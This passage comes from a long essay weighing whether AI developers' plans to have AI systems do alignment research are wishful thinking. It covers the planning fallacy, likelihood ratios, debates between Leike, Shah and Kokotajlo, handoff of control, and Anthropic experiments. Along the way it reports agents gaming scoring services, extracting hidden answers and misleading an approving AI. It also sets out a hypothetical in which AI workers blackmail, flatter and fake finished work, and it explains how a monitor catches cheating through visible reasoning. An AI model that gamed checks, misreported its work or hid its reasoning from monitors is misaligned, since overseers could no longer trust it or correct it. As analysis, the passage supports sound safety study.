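People can also be overconfident when wishful thinking plays little part. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) examined why people trust their own schedules while knowing that most similar projects have run late. They asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the last semester of their honours thesis course, when they would hand in the thesis. The students who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than 30% of all the students met their best-estimate date, and fewer than half met the date they had given on the assumption that "everything went as poorly as it possibly could".

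In another of their studies, students were on average 74% certain that they would finish a piece of coursework by the time they predicted, but they did so in 37% of cases. The researchers had told some of them that the study was meant to check the accuracy of their predictions, but those students were just as overoptimistic as the rest. The prospect of a check therefore does not always prevent overoptimism. *Backward planning*, a later paper on completion times, cites studies that found the same overoptimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

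Buehler and colleagues argue that people's predictions are too optimistic mainly because they think about how the work will go and don't consult their own record. They asked students to think aloud while estimating when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about how the work would go, 3% were about what might go wrong and 7% were about past experience. When the researchers had students connect their prediction with their own record, the bias disappeared. Desire may still play some part, because Buehler and colleagues suspect that people are quickest to explain away their record when they dislike what it implies.

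Developers who write a roadmap to aligned superintelligence are also telling a story about how the work will go, so they may well make the same mistake. They would then be overconfident, as the critics say, but hope would not be the main reason. The students' remedy is hard to apply to them, though, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence before and people disagree about which past projects are similar. A pessimist might choose the Sydney Opera House, which opened ten years late and cost more than fourteen times the original estimate, while an optimist might choose Apollo, which met its deadline. Lateness also matters more here than it did for the students, because a thesis is still worth having three weeks late, but a method for aligning a superintelligence may be useless if it arrives after the superintelligence does.

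The students' predictions were still useful, because those who predicted longer times tended to take longer (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77). A supervisor who knew about the usual delay could have multiplied each student's figure by 1.6 to get a reasonable forecast. Outsiders can't correct developers' forecasts about superintelligence this way, because none of those forecasts can yet be compared with an outcome.

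### When a motive counts against a belief

A plan can be sound even if its author believes in it only because she wants it to work. Judging a claim false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for one common form of it, explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is wrong. In a 1941 essay, excerpted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, others have to work through the sum themselves rather than examine his state of mind. Only if the sum turns out wrong does it make sense to ask what led him astray. Lewis named the fallacy after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his mother answer his father's point about triangles by saying that he made it because he was a man. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim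 in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes the essay as also saying that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes.

A critic who dismisses a plan as hopium without showing what is wrong with it is making Bulver's mistake, and so is a developer who attributes the critics' arguments to a gloomy temperament instead of answering them. C. S. Lewis illustrated the mistake with a bank balance, which anyone who can add can check. Alignment plans are harder to check. A minister deciding whether to regulate AI cannot assess a technical argument about training methods in an afternoon, and nobody can yet determine whether a plan will work for superintelligence. People who cannot check an argument themselves have to decide how far to trust the people making it, so it is reasonable to ask about those people's motives.

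The philosopher Roger White takes up this kind of challenge in *You just believe that because* (2010). He begins with his own belief that a man called Tom has a baby boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, usually a boy's name. The memory both causes the belief and is his ground for holding it, so merely saying what caused a belief is not a criticism of it. The challenge has force when the cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. If White believed that the baby was a boy only because he had always wanted Tom to have a son, he would have believed it just as firmly if the baby were a girl.

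A person can have both a motive for believing something and good grounds for it. A mother would probably believe her son innocent of a burglary whatever he had done, so the police learn little when she says he is. But if she has a wedding video that shows him dancing in another city at the time, the video is as strong as if a stranger had supplied it. Likewise, a developer's hopes affect how much her word is worth, but not how strong her evidence is.

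### What an optimist's word is worth

Likelihood ratios show how much a motive weakens someone's testimony as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an alignment plan is sound, and then hears a company's research director say that she is optimistic about it. The listener thinks there is a 90% chance she would say this if the plan were sound. If it were not, she would probably still say it, with a 75% chance, because she has staked her career on it. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.75, or 1.2, so the listener should move from 50% to about 55%.

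Now suppose the director would have only a 0.2 probability of being optimistic about an unsound plan. The ratio is then 4.5, and the same words should raise the listener's confidence that the plan is sound to about 82%. The two cases differ only in how likely she is to speak well of an unsound plan, since she is equally likely to speak well of a sound one in both.

If the director with the staked career admits serious doubts instead, the listener should give her words much more weight. On the same figures, the probability that she would admit doubts is 0.1 if the plan is sound and 0.25 if it is not. The ratio is 0.4, so the listener's confidence in the plan should fall from 50% to about 29%. That change is more than four times as large as the one her optimism would justify. For this reason, Hubinger's admission about superintelligence deserves more weight than a cheerful statement from the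 same company would.

Hearing from more optimists adds less evidence when their views aren't independent. Ten independent speakers with a ratio of 1.2 each would take the listener from 50% to 86%. But ten employees of one company share a workplace, a management and many of the same reasons for optimism. If all ten would have said the same thing for the same reason, the listener learns nothing from the other nine after hearing the first.

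These calculations don't require the director to be hopeful. Her chance of praising an unsound plan would be just as high if the company hired only optimists, or if its press office rewrote everything she said. Dev, who exaggerates for investors, is as poor a source as Clara, who deceives herself. Critics can therefore argue that outsiders should give little weight to developers' stated confidence without claiming that hope explains it. They need to show only that developers would have sounded confident whether or not their plans were sound. That claim is about what people say under different circumstances, which is easier to test than why they believe it.

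The discount applies only to the director's word, not to anything others can examine. For example, other researchers could repeat OpenAI's experiment with model-written comments on summaries, and their result would not depend on what OpenAI's researchers had hoped to find. A motive can still mislead readers by affecting which results get published. If a company runs ten experiments and publishes only the three best, its readers get accurate results but a misleading picture overall. Readers who suspect this have good reason to ask for the other seven results.

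### The same test for pessimists

Critics have motives too, though they can rarely be accused of wishful thinking in the strict sense, since hardly anybody wants AI to kill everyone. Some may be holding back their optimism for fear of disappointment, which Krizan and Windschitl note people sometimes do. As with the research director, the question is whether a pessimist would have said the same thing without the motive.

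In many cases the answer is probably yes. People who think AI may well end humanity have a strong reason to go into AI safety, and people who find the idea silly seldom make a career of refuting it. The average estimate of that risk among safety researchers therefore partly reflects who chose to enter the field. Suppose a full-time critic would warn against 95% of unsound plans and 80% of sound ones. Her warning should lower a listener's confidence that a plan is sound from 50% to about 46%. Hearing from the research director whose career is at stake as well would bring the listener back to 50%, so the listener would have to read what both have written to judge the plan.

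The opinion of colleagues can have a similar effect. The writer Scott Alexander describes an example in *Against SURA* (2026), which argues against the view that AI companies with safety concerns must stop on their own, whatever their rivals do. He would prefer a global pause. If that proves impossible, he thinks the companies that take alignment seriously should pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts, and use the time to do alignment research with the help of AI systems close to superintelligence. Alexander says older members of the AI safety community "heap scorn on" AI-assisted alignment research and act as if everybody knew it had already been refuted. Where that is so, a young researcher who thinks the fallback might work has a reason to keep quiet, and the apparent agreement around her is weaker evidence. Alexander is arguing for the fallback, however, and his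 opponents might describe their own tone differently. He also gives a respectable reason for the community's change of emphasis, which is that a global pause looked more achievable after ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI.

The most common suspicion about warnings is that they serve the companies. In September 2026 the journalist Judd Legum published *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Legum found Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models, although Nolan reported that the company had taken steps to pause training.

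Alexander replied to suspicions of this kind in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He distinguishes three stories about why companies talk of extinction: to make their products sound powerful, to distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to win regulations that shut out smaller competitors. He thinks all three are clearly false and would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots.

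Part of his evidence is that experts with no commercial stake are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over the future. The survey also helps with the problem of who joins the safety field, because it drew on AI researchers in general. But it supports concern rather than despair. A 10% chance is far below MIRI's 90%, and believing the risk is that high does not imply any view of a particular company's plan.

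Alexander also points to people who were willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Someone who risked that much money to speak is unlikely to be making a sales pitch. But his view is a poor guide to what his former colleagues think, since the most worried employees are the most likely to leave.

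His best evidence is that Amodei's fear predates Anthropic. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about what to do about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. A wish to sell Anthropic's products therefore cannot have caused his fear, though it might still affect how loudly the company repeats the warning or which regulations it asks for. The timing also does not refute Legum's complaint, because a man can be sincerely afraid and still propose weak remedies.

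The same test of timing gives developers accused of hopium a much weaker defense. Amodei was afraid of superintelligence before he had a company, but any confidence he has in Anthropic's way of handling it must have formed while he was building Anthropic. A company can profit from saying both that AI is dangerous and that it is safest in the company's own hands. Alexander gives good reasons to think the leaders mean what they say about the danger, but they could still be wrong about how well they can handle it.

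## Having AI do alignment research: the arguments

Jan Leike has made the fullest public case for having AI systems do alignment research. He co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 plan, and in the summer of 2023 he gave two long interviews about why he thought such a plan could succeed. He told Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours that it was "pretty likely going to work". But he also told Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligence, or even a system significantly smarter than people.

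### Leike's case

Leike was optimistic largely because he had chosen an easier target than aligning a superintelligence directly. People would only have to align a system about as good at alignment research as the best human researchers, and be confident that they had succeeded. That system would work out how to align a somewhat better successor, which would do the same for the next, until some later generation could do research that is beyond people. He thought the final solution would look very different from today's training, and hoped it might include formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property.

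The plan depends on people being able to judge the research they receive. Leike thinks they often can, because checking work is easier than producing it. Finding every bug in a large program is hard, but once an assistant has pointed one out, a programmer can quickly confirm it. People can therefore supervise the assistant that finds bugs, and use its findings to supervise the system that writes the program. Such assistants improve as AI does, even though human reviewers don't get cleverer. Leike calls methods of this kind "scalable oversight", and they include the recursive reward modelling in OpenAI's 2022 plan.

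The rest of the case is that AI could increase the amount of research labour. A new human researcher takes years to train, while a company with one good AI researcher can run more copies of it by buying more chips. Leike argued that alignment would gain more from this than the rest of AI research would, because far fewer people work on alignment.

Whether alignment research would gain more than capability research depends on how companies divide the AI labour. Suppose a company has 1,000 people making its models more capable and 100 people working on alignment. If it gives each group 10,000 AI researchers, the groups end up almost equal, at 11,000 and 10,100. If it divides the AI researchers in proportion to its staff, capability research stays ten times as large as alignment research, and both go faster.

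### The Superalignment programme

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to carry out this plan. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. They gave themselves four years, until mid-2027, to solve the alignment of superintelligence. They would first build a trustworthy automated researcher of roughly human level and then have it work on the remaining problems. OpenAI said in the announcement that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction.

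Leike told Wiblin that nobody knew how much time there was, so the team had picked an ambitious deadline that it thought it could meet. OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, including what it had ordered but not yet received. Leike said this was much more than three times what the company had been investing in alignment. But the promise was for a fixed amount, and the company kept buying chips. If OpenAI's total computing power grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of the total.

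One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities even faster than its investment in alignment. Leike answered that the right comparison was between OpenAI's current and earlier investment in alignment. That comparison shows how much harder OpenAI was trying, but not whether alignment research would keep up with the systems it was supposed to make safe.

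Leike took the promise as a sign that OpenAI was serious, since "nobody forced them to" make it, though the promise was not enforceable. He was also fairly confident that the team would get more computing power if it had a good plan for using it. In May 2024 he resigned, complaining that OpenAI had deprived the team of resources, and the company disbanded the team. He then joined Anthropic, where he planned to continue working on automated alignment research, according to *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*.

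The team existed for less than a quarter of the four years it had given itself, so its end is little evidence about whether the approach can work. Leike may have been right that the research was likely to succeed if OpenAI supported it for that long, but his estimate left out how likely OpenAI was to do so, which an outsider also needed to know.

### Tasks with a score and tasks that need judgement

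Some alignment research is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The rest is judgement about what is worth doing, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight or what to study next after finishing a paper. A program can often score an engineering task, for instance by testing whether the code runs or whether an error rate has fallen, and developers can train a model on millions of such scores, but they have no comparable score for whether a line of research was wise. Leike expected the AI industry to automate the engineering anyway, and thought the job of alignment teams was to find out how to automate the judgement.

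Automation has since moved quickly. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies' reports cover AI research in general, and do not show how much of the judgement needed for alignment research can come from AI systems.

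Leike told Filan that he wanted AI to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. Simple arithmetic explains why he aimed so high. Let *a* be the share of the work that AI does, measured by the time people used to spend on it. If the AI takes almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a*)

If AI does 26% of the work, research goes about 1.35 times as fast. At 99% it goes 100 times as fast, and at 99.9%, 1,000 times. Suppose engineering takes up four-fifths of researchers' time. If AI does all of the engineering but people still make every judgement, research goes five times as fast, and buying more chips will not raise that figure. Most of the gain that Leike hoped for would therefore come from letting AI make the judgements, which are the hardest part for people to check.

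### When bad research looks good

Critics of AI-assisted research suspect that much alignment research, unlike a finished sudoku, is hard to check. An argument that some training method will keep working in a superintelligence could look convincing for years and still be wrong, because no experiment on today's systems would expose the mistake. Leike told Filan that the problem was "still so vague and confusing" and that experts disagreed about the most promising directions. His point was that this made AI's help especially valuable. But the disagreement also supports the critics, because experts would probably agree more about existing research if good alignment research were easy to recognize.

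Even if checking proposals is much easier than producing them, it may also not be reliable enough. Suppose AI researchers write 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. Human reviewers accept nine of the sound ones and about 50 (5%) of the unsound ones. The reviewers have judged 95% of the proposals correctly, yet about 85% of the proposals they accepted are unsound. For nine in ten accepted proposals to be sound, the reviewers could accept only about one in a thousand of the unsound ones. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever good ideas are rare and bad ones are easy to produce.

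Training can make the reviewers' job harder. Leike told Wiblin that a model rewarded for work that reviewers approve of may learn the rule "I shouldn't make the kind of mistakes humans would find". Developers want it to avoid every mistake it knows is a mistake. He also pointed out that a system that wants to help and one that only pretends to would look exactly the same while people were watching.

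Leike answers that developers should keep the methods that train a system strictly separate from the methods that test it. Developers can also look inside a model, erase its memory and see whether it is consistent across situations, which no examiner can do with a human candidate. These advantages help most when developers know what a failure would look like, but in research on superintelligence, they may not know which of two plausible proposals is the failure.

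### Whether a useful researcher would already be dangerous

Filan put another common objection to Leike. A system that can solve alignment has to be creative, able to plan towards a goal and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. Such a system might also be good at deceiving its developers. Filan asked what problems would be left for it to solve if they had to align it before they could safely use it. OpenAI had conceded in its 2022 plan that even the least capable system that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous.

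Leike replied that this was an empirical question, because nobody knew the order in which models would acquire these abilities. Developers can measure how well a model tells consistent lies, or how well it could copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps with research. If a model becomes useful well before it becomes dangerous, they have time to use it. The same model could help build a more capable one, but Leike pointed out that a large training run takes months, and alignment researchers could use the existing model in the meantime. He also expected systems vastly smarter than people to bring many new problems to solve.

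He also thought that an AI doing research would not need long-term goals. It could do small, separate jobs, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and developers could combine the results. Filan objected that a system has to take the whole project into account to know which experiment should come next. Leike agreed, but said that developers could describe the project in the system's instructions. In training, they would reward suggestions that looked good to a person, without waiting four years to find out whether the project had succeeded, so the system would get no practice in pursuing a four-year goal. But its training would again depend on people's ability to tell a good suggestion from one that only looks good.

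Leike accepted that a researcher trained on small jobs would be less capable than one trained on whole projects. He thought OpenAI could accept the loss because an internal research assistant, unlike a chatbot, does not have to compete in the market. That reply is weaker now, because AI companies compete on the speed of their research and give their systems jobs that would take a person days. A company could still keep a less capable assistant for alignment work alone, but it would then rely on that assistant to make safe whatever its faster AI researcher produced.

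### Is it like hiring people?

Rohin Shah, who led the writing of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, often hears that every company's plan is to have AI systems do its "alignment homework". He disputed this in an online exchange around the time Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, comparing the use of AI for research to hiring. He has a lot of work to do and wants to hire the most competent people he can, including people more competent than he is. Some of them may be disruptive, and some may do work that looks good only because he is bad at judging it, so he has to guard against both. He thinks these risks are more severe with AI. Even so, he said, it would be very misleading to describe his safety plan as hiring people and having them do the work.

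DeepMind's paper supports him. It discusses AI-driven alignment research mainly as a background assumption that AI that speeds up capabilities work can speed up safety work too. Shah expected critics to answer that the paper's two lines of defence could not work on very powerful AI, which would leave DeepMind relying on AI to do alignment research in practice. He objected that a statement about DeepMind's plan has to describe what DeepMind believes. He also thinks amplified oversight and interpretability could keep working for systems far more capable than today's.

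DeepMind could therefore still be thinking wishfully, but about different methods. To support the charge, a critic has to show that the company is too confident in amplified oversight, which depends on some of the same assumptions about checking.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who risked his equity to be able to criticize the company, answered Shah with a story about a nonprofit that hires ten thousand copies of a worker who thinks fifty times as fast as anyone else. The founders plan to retire and leave the organization to such workers, who belong to a family called Claude, after Anthropic's models. In staged tests during recruitment, some blackmail a colleague to keep their jobs, and later applicants know such tests exist. Once hired, they do good work about 98% of the time, as far as anyone can tell. In the other 2%, they seem to mislead their managers knowingly, for example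 by saying they have finished a task when they have not. They also flatter people, and sometimes they find the tests a manager will use to grade their code and write something that passes without solving the problem.

Each new group of workers does better on the recruitment tests, and the founders grow more confident. Their friends outside the organization stay worried, because they have always feared the much cleverer workers who will come later. The founders reply that the current workers will have improved the hiring system by then.

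Kokotajlo's story also explains how an error could pass from one generation of AI to the next. If the founders put a few untrustworthy workers in charge of recruitment, those workers will hire more like themselves. The outcome depends on how much of the error each generation corrects. If each generation passes on 0.8 times the error it inherited, about a tenth of the original error is left after ten generations, but if the factor is 1.2, the error grows to about six times its original size. Leike's plan requires this factor to stay below 1. That may happen if more capable systems are better at finding mistakes, but systems with the wrong goals may also become better at hiding them. Nobody can yet measure the factor for systems much smarter than people.

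Shah replied that Kokotajlo thought too highly of human employees. He said that people also fail staged tests of character, prepare for interviews, mislead their managers and flatter senior colleagues, but are better than AI systems at not getting caught. He was less sure that people cheat on their assignments as often as AI systems do. He argued that organizations already have imperfect remedies for these faults, and that developers have many more ways to correct an AI than an employer has to correct a person. If AI-driven alignment research had no other problems, Shah said, he would be optimistic enough to work on something else.

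Kokotajlo didn't think organizations coped well even with human workers. Nonprofits often drift from their original mission as they grow, and he expected AI workers who think fifty times as fast to make this much worse. Shah agreed that such drift happens, but he did not see it as a massive risk that somebody had to solve, and he had thought they were discussing whether AI would kill everyone.

The comparison with hiring also leaves out an advantage of a varied staff. If two people each miss one serious flaw in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one flaw in a hundred. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same flaws, in which case the second review adds nothing. Agreement among ten thousand copies could look like a consensus of experts when it is only one opinion.

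Shah and Kokotajlo agreed about the evidence that matters most to the hopium charge, which is how AI systems have behaved so far. Shah said this behaviour should not make anyone feel much better about the risk that later systems will scheme against their developers, because current systems are still not that capable. His optimism does not depend on assuming that later systems will behave like today's Claude or Gemini.

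### Do the companies mean to hand over control?

By late 2026, people were also arguing about whether AI companies intended to stay in control at all, and they used similar words for two different things. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean the companies' gradual delegation of all their AI research and development to AI agents, including decisions about whether a model is safe and whether to release it. As the agents take on more of the work, the tasks people still do become bottlenecks, and Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand those over as well. The handoff is complete when no human remains in the loop. The pressure could become strong because, by the speed-up formula, when AI does 99% of the work almost instantly, nearly all the remaining delay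 comes from the people doing the last 1%.

"Handover" usually refers to society as a whole. In Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), it means that humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that this one was much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take charge "the silent consensus" of his industry. He rejected it in an October lecture at Harvard and later adapted the lecture, speaking for himself, as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). In The Harvard Crimson's report on the lecture, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share the belief because they think the outcome is inevitable,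 not because they agree that it is good.

People who expect a handover they do not want are not guilty of hopium, since wishful thinking means believing something because you want it to be true. They may still be wrong that it is inevitable. The belief could also be convenient, because someone who thinks he cannot change the outcome need not ask whether he should stop contributing to it.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to unnamed sources, some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in 2024 that AI systems would come to lead research projects and give orders to the humans working on them. In February 2026, he said that people would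 want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But Mills noted that Amodei had also foreseen many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that he did not think people should surrender their free will to AI, and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but distinguished this from letting it complete a particular job, such as designing a cancer drug. But he said meaningful human supervision of AI research should remain, because if AI systems built successive generations of frontier models too autonomously, AI's abilities could grow faster than people could control or adapt to. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

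In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements. Mowshowitz reports that Leike has also disavowed the silent consensus. That fits Leike's 2023 statement to Filan that humans should always stay in the loop somehow, even after they could no longer understand everything AI systems were doing.

A developer can sincerely oppose a handover of society and still carry out most of the handoff that Pistillo and colleagues describe. If AI did 99.9% of alignment research, as Leike hoped, people would still do one task in a thousand, but they would control the research only if they understood it well enough to reject it when it was wrong. Otherwise they would just be signing it off. Amodei recognizes this difference when he calls for meaningful supervision, but people at Anthropic will find the work harder to supervise as AI does more of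 it. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that, according to the company, Claude was already writing over 90% of its codebase in September.

Mowshowitz accepts that most company leaders dislike the idea of a handover, but he complains that they have nothing better to offer, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He also discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control. Barak thinks people could use AI to stay in charge of AI but would quickly lose control on the current path. According to Mowshowitz, Barak's proposal would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know of a good way to set one.

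Denials like Amodei's and Leike's show what developers want to happen, but a critic who suspects wishful thinking will ask why they expect it to happen. Tracking how much of the research people still do and understand would be one way to find out whether they are keeping control. Apollo Research wants governments to obtain reports from the companies on how much of their AI development they have automated.

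## Having AI do alignment research: the experiments

Researchers can already test parts of Leike's plan on today's models. In April 2026, Leike and four colleagues at Anthropic published one such test, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.). They gave nine AI agents an open alignment problem and let them work on it for five days with very little guidance.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

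Leike and others at OpenAI introduced the problem in 2023. It imitates, on a small scale, people supervising a superintelligence. A small language model stands in for the people and a larger one for the superintelligence. The small model, the teacher, labels the better reply in pairs of chatbot replies. Its labels are often wrong, but the researchers train the larger model, the student, on them. The student may copy the teacher's mistakes. But if it can already tell good replies from bad fairly well, even faulty labels may be enough to bring out that ability.

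Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches if the researchers train it on correct labels instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 65% right has recovered 5 of the 20 points, or 0.25. A result of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes didn't lower the student's score.

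Wen and colleagues used two freely available Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. With the invented scores above, a student with that result would be right 64.6% of the time.

Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own workspace, a vague suggestion about where to start, a forum for sharing findings with the other eight, and a scoring service that returned the performance gap recovered for any set of answers. The agents chose their own ideas and ran the experiments. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached 0.97, or 79.4% in the same example. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

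The agents may not have been better researchers per hour than the two people. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people also kept to existing methods, while the agents could start from the people's code and invent their own. But Leike's plan requires only that AI can do real alignment research and that a company can get more of it by paying for more computing power. The experiment supports both premises for a problem of this kind.

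Copies of one model seem to share ideas as well as blind spots, so the agents needed separate starting suggestions to keep their work varied. When Wen and colleagues left those suggestions out, the nine copies soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human result.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of whether the agents' two leading methods worked beyond the data that produced them. The researchers tried both on two new tasks, judging answers to maths problems and judging computer code. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in code, where the best human-tuned method had recovered about half as much. The other method recovered 0.75 in maths but made the student worse at code.

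Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. It raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported in its headline that the results "vanished in production", which is a fair description, but of only one trial. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 on the original task. They suspect they set it up badly, because it relied on a signal from the student that was too weak in the new setting. The trial is therefore poor evidence that the agents' ideas cannot help a commercial model. But the plan needs research on small models to carry over to much larger ones, and so far this experiment has produced no evidence that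 it does.

The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. In code, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the program to find out. Some trained the same model repeatedly and kept the version that happened to score best, or used the scoring service to work out a few of the hidden answers. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

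Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it caught and says that the results stand. The agents could still request unlimited scores, so the 0.97 probably slightly overstates how well their best method works, and the results on new tasks are a better guide. The more serious problem is that the researchers had the correct labels all along, because they needed them to calculate the ceiling. Knowing the right answers makes cheating much easier to notice. People supervising a superintelligence would not have the right answers, so they would have to trust a method developed on other problems whose answers they knew.

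### Ten failures with known tests

In August 2026, two of the same researchers and a new colleague published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a study closer to a developer's everyday safety work. They had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small, freely available models. The ten included deception, flattery (agreeing with a user's false belief), giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help out of a model), seeking power, and gaming a goal instead of doing what the user wants.

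A team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again. Three to five public tests measured each failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. They averaged these figures so that a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. The researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also forbade the agents to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and had another AI read the code of every method before it ran.

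The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for gaming a goal), with 82% for deception. For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always in longer simulated conversations in which an auditing program called Petri tries to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one test to optimize, their methods did not carry over in this way. Using several different tests of the same fault seems to force a real change in behaviour.

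The researchers also asked 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of them, no human idea both improved the results on every test and left the model's general abilities intact. Starting the agents with a human idea did not help them.

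Anthropic's example is deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs and the human ideas closed 20% on average. But this compares the best method from each agent run with a typical human proposal. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. The agents also saw about 150 scores and kept the method with the highest, while the people saw none. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining the methods that agents find.

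The last part of the August study is closest to the central step of Leike's plan, in which one AI system helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on an index of general ability. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

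That supports the premise that each generation can help with the next. But it covers only one short step, and the final score came from the same kind of Petri audit that Sonnet was working towards. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements in any of their experiments would last through the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that makes a model into a capable agent.

An automated monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none of the 39 produced a method that the researchers reported. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the AI that approved its plans. The monitor could catch the cheating because the agents tended to write down what they were doing as they reasoned. The researchers warn that a system that tried harder to hide its cheating might succeed.

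They also think that even better agents could only work on failures that somebody has already learned to measure. A new failure has no test, and one that appears only after days of independent work is slow to test. They therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. A revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

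### Research tasks at OpenAI

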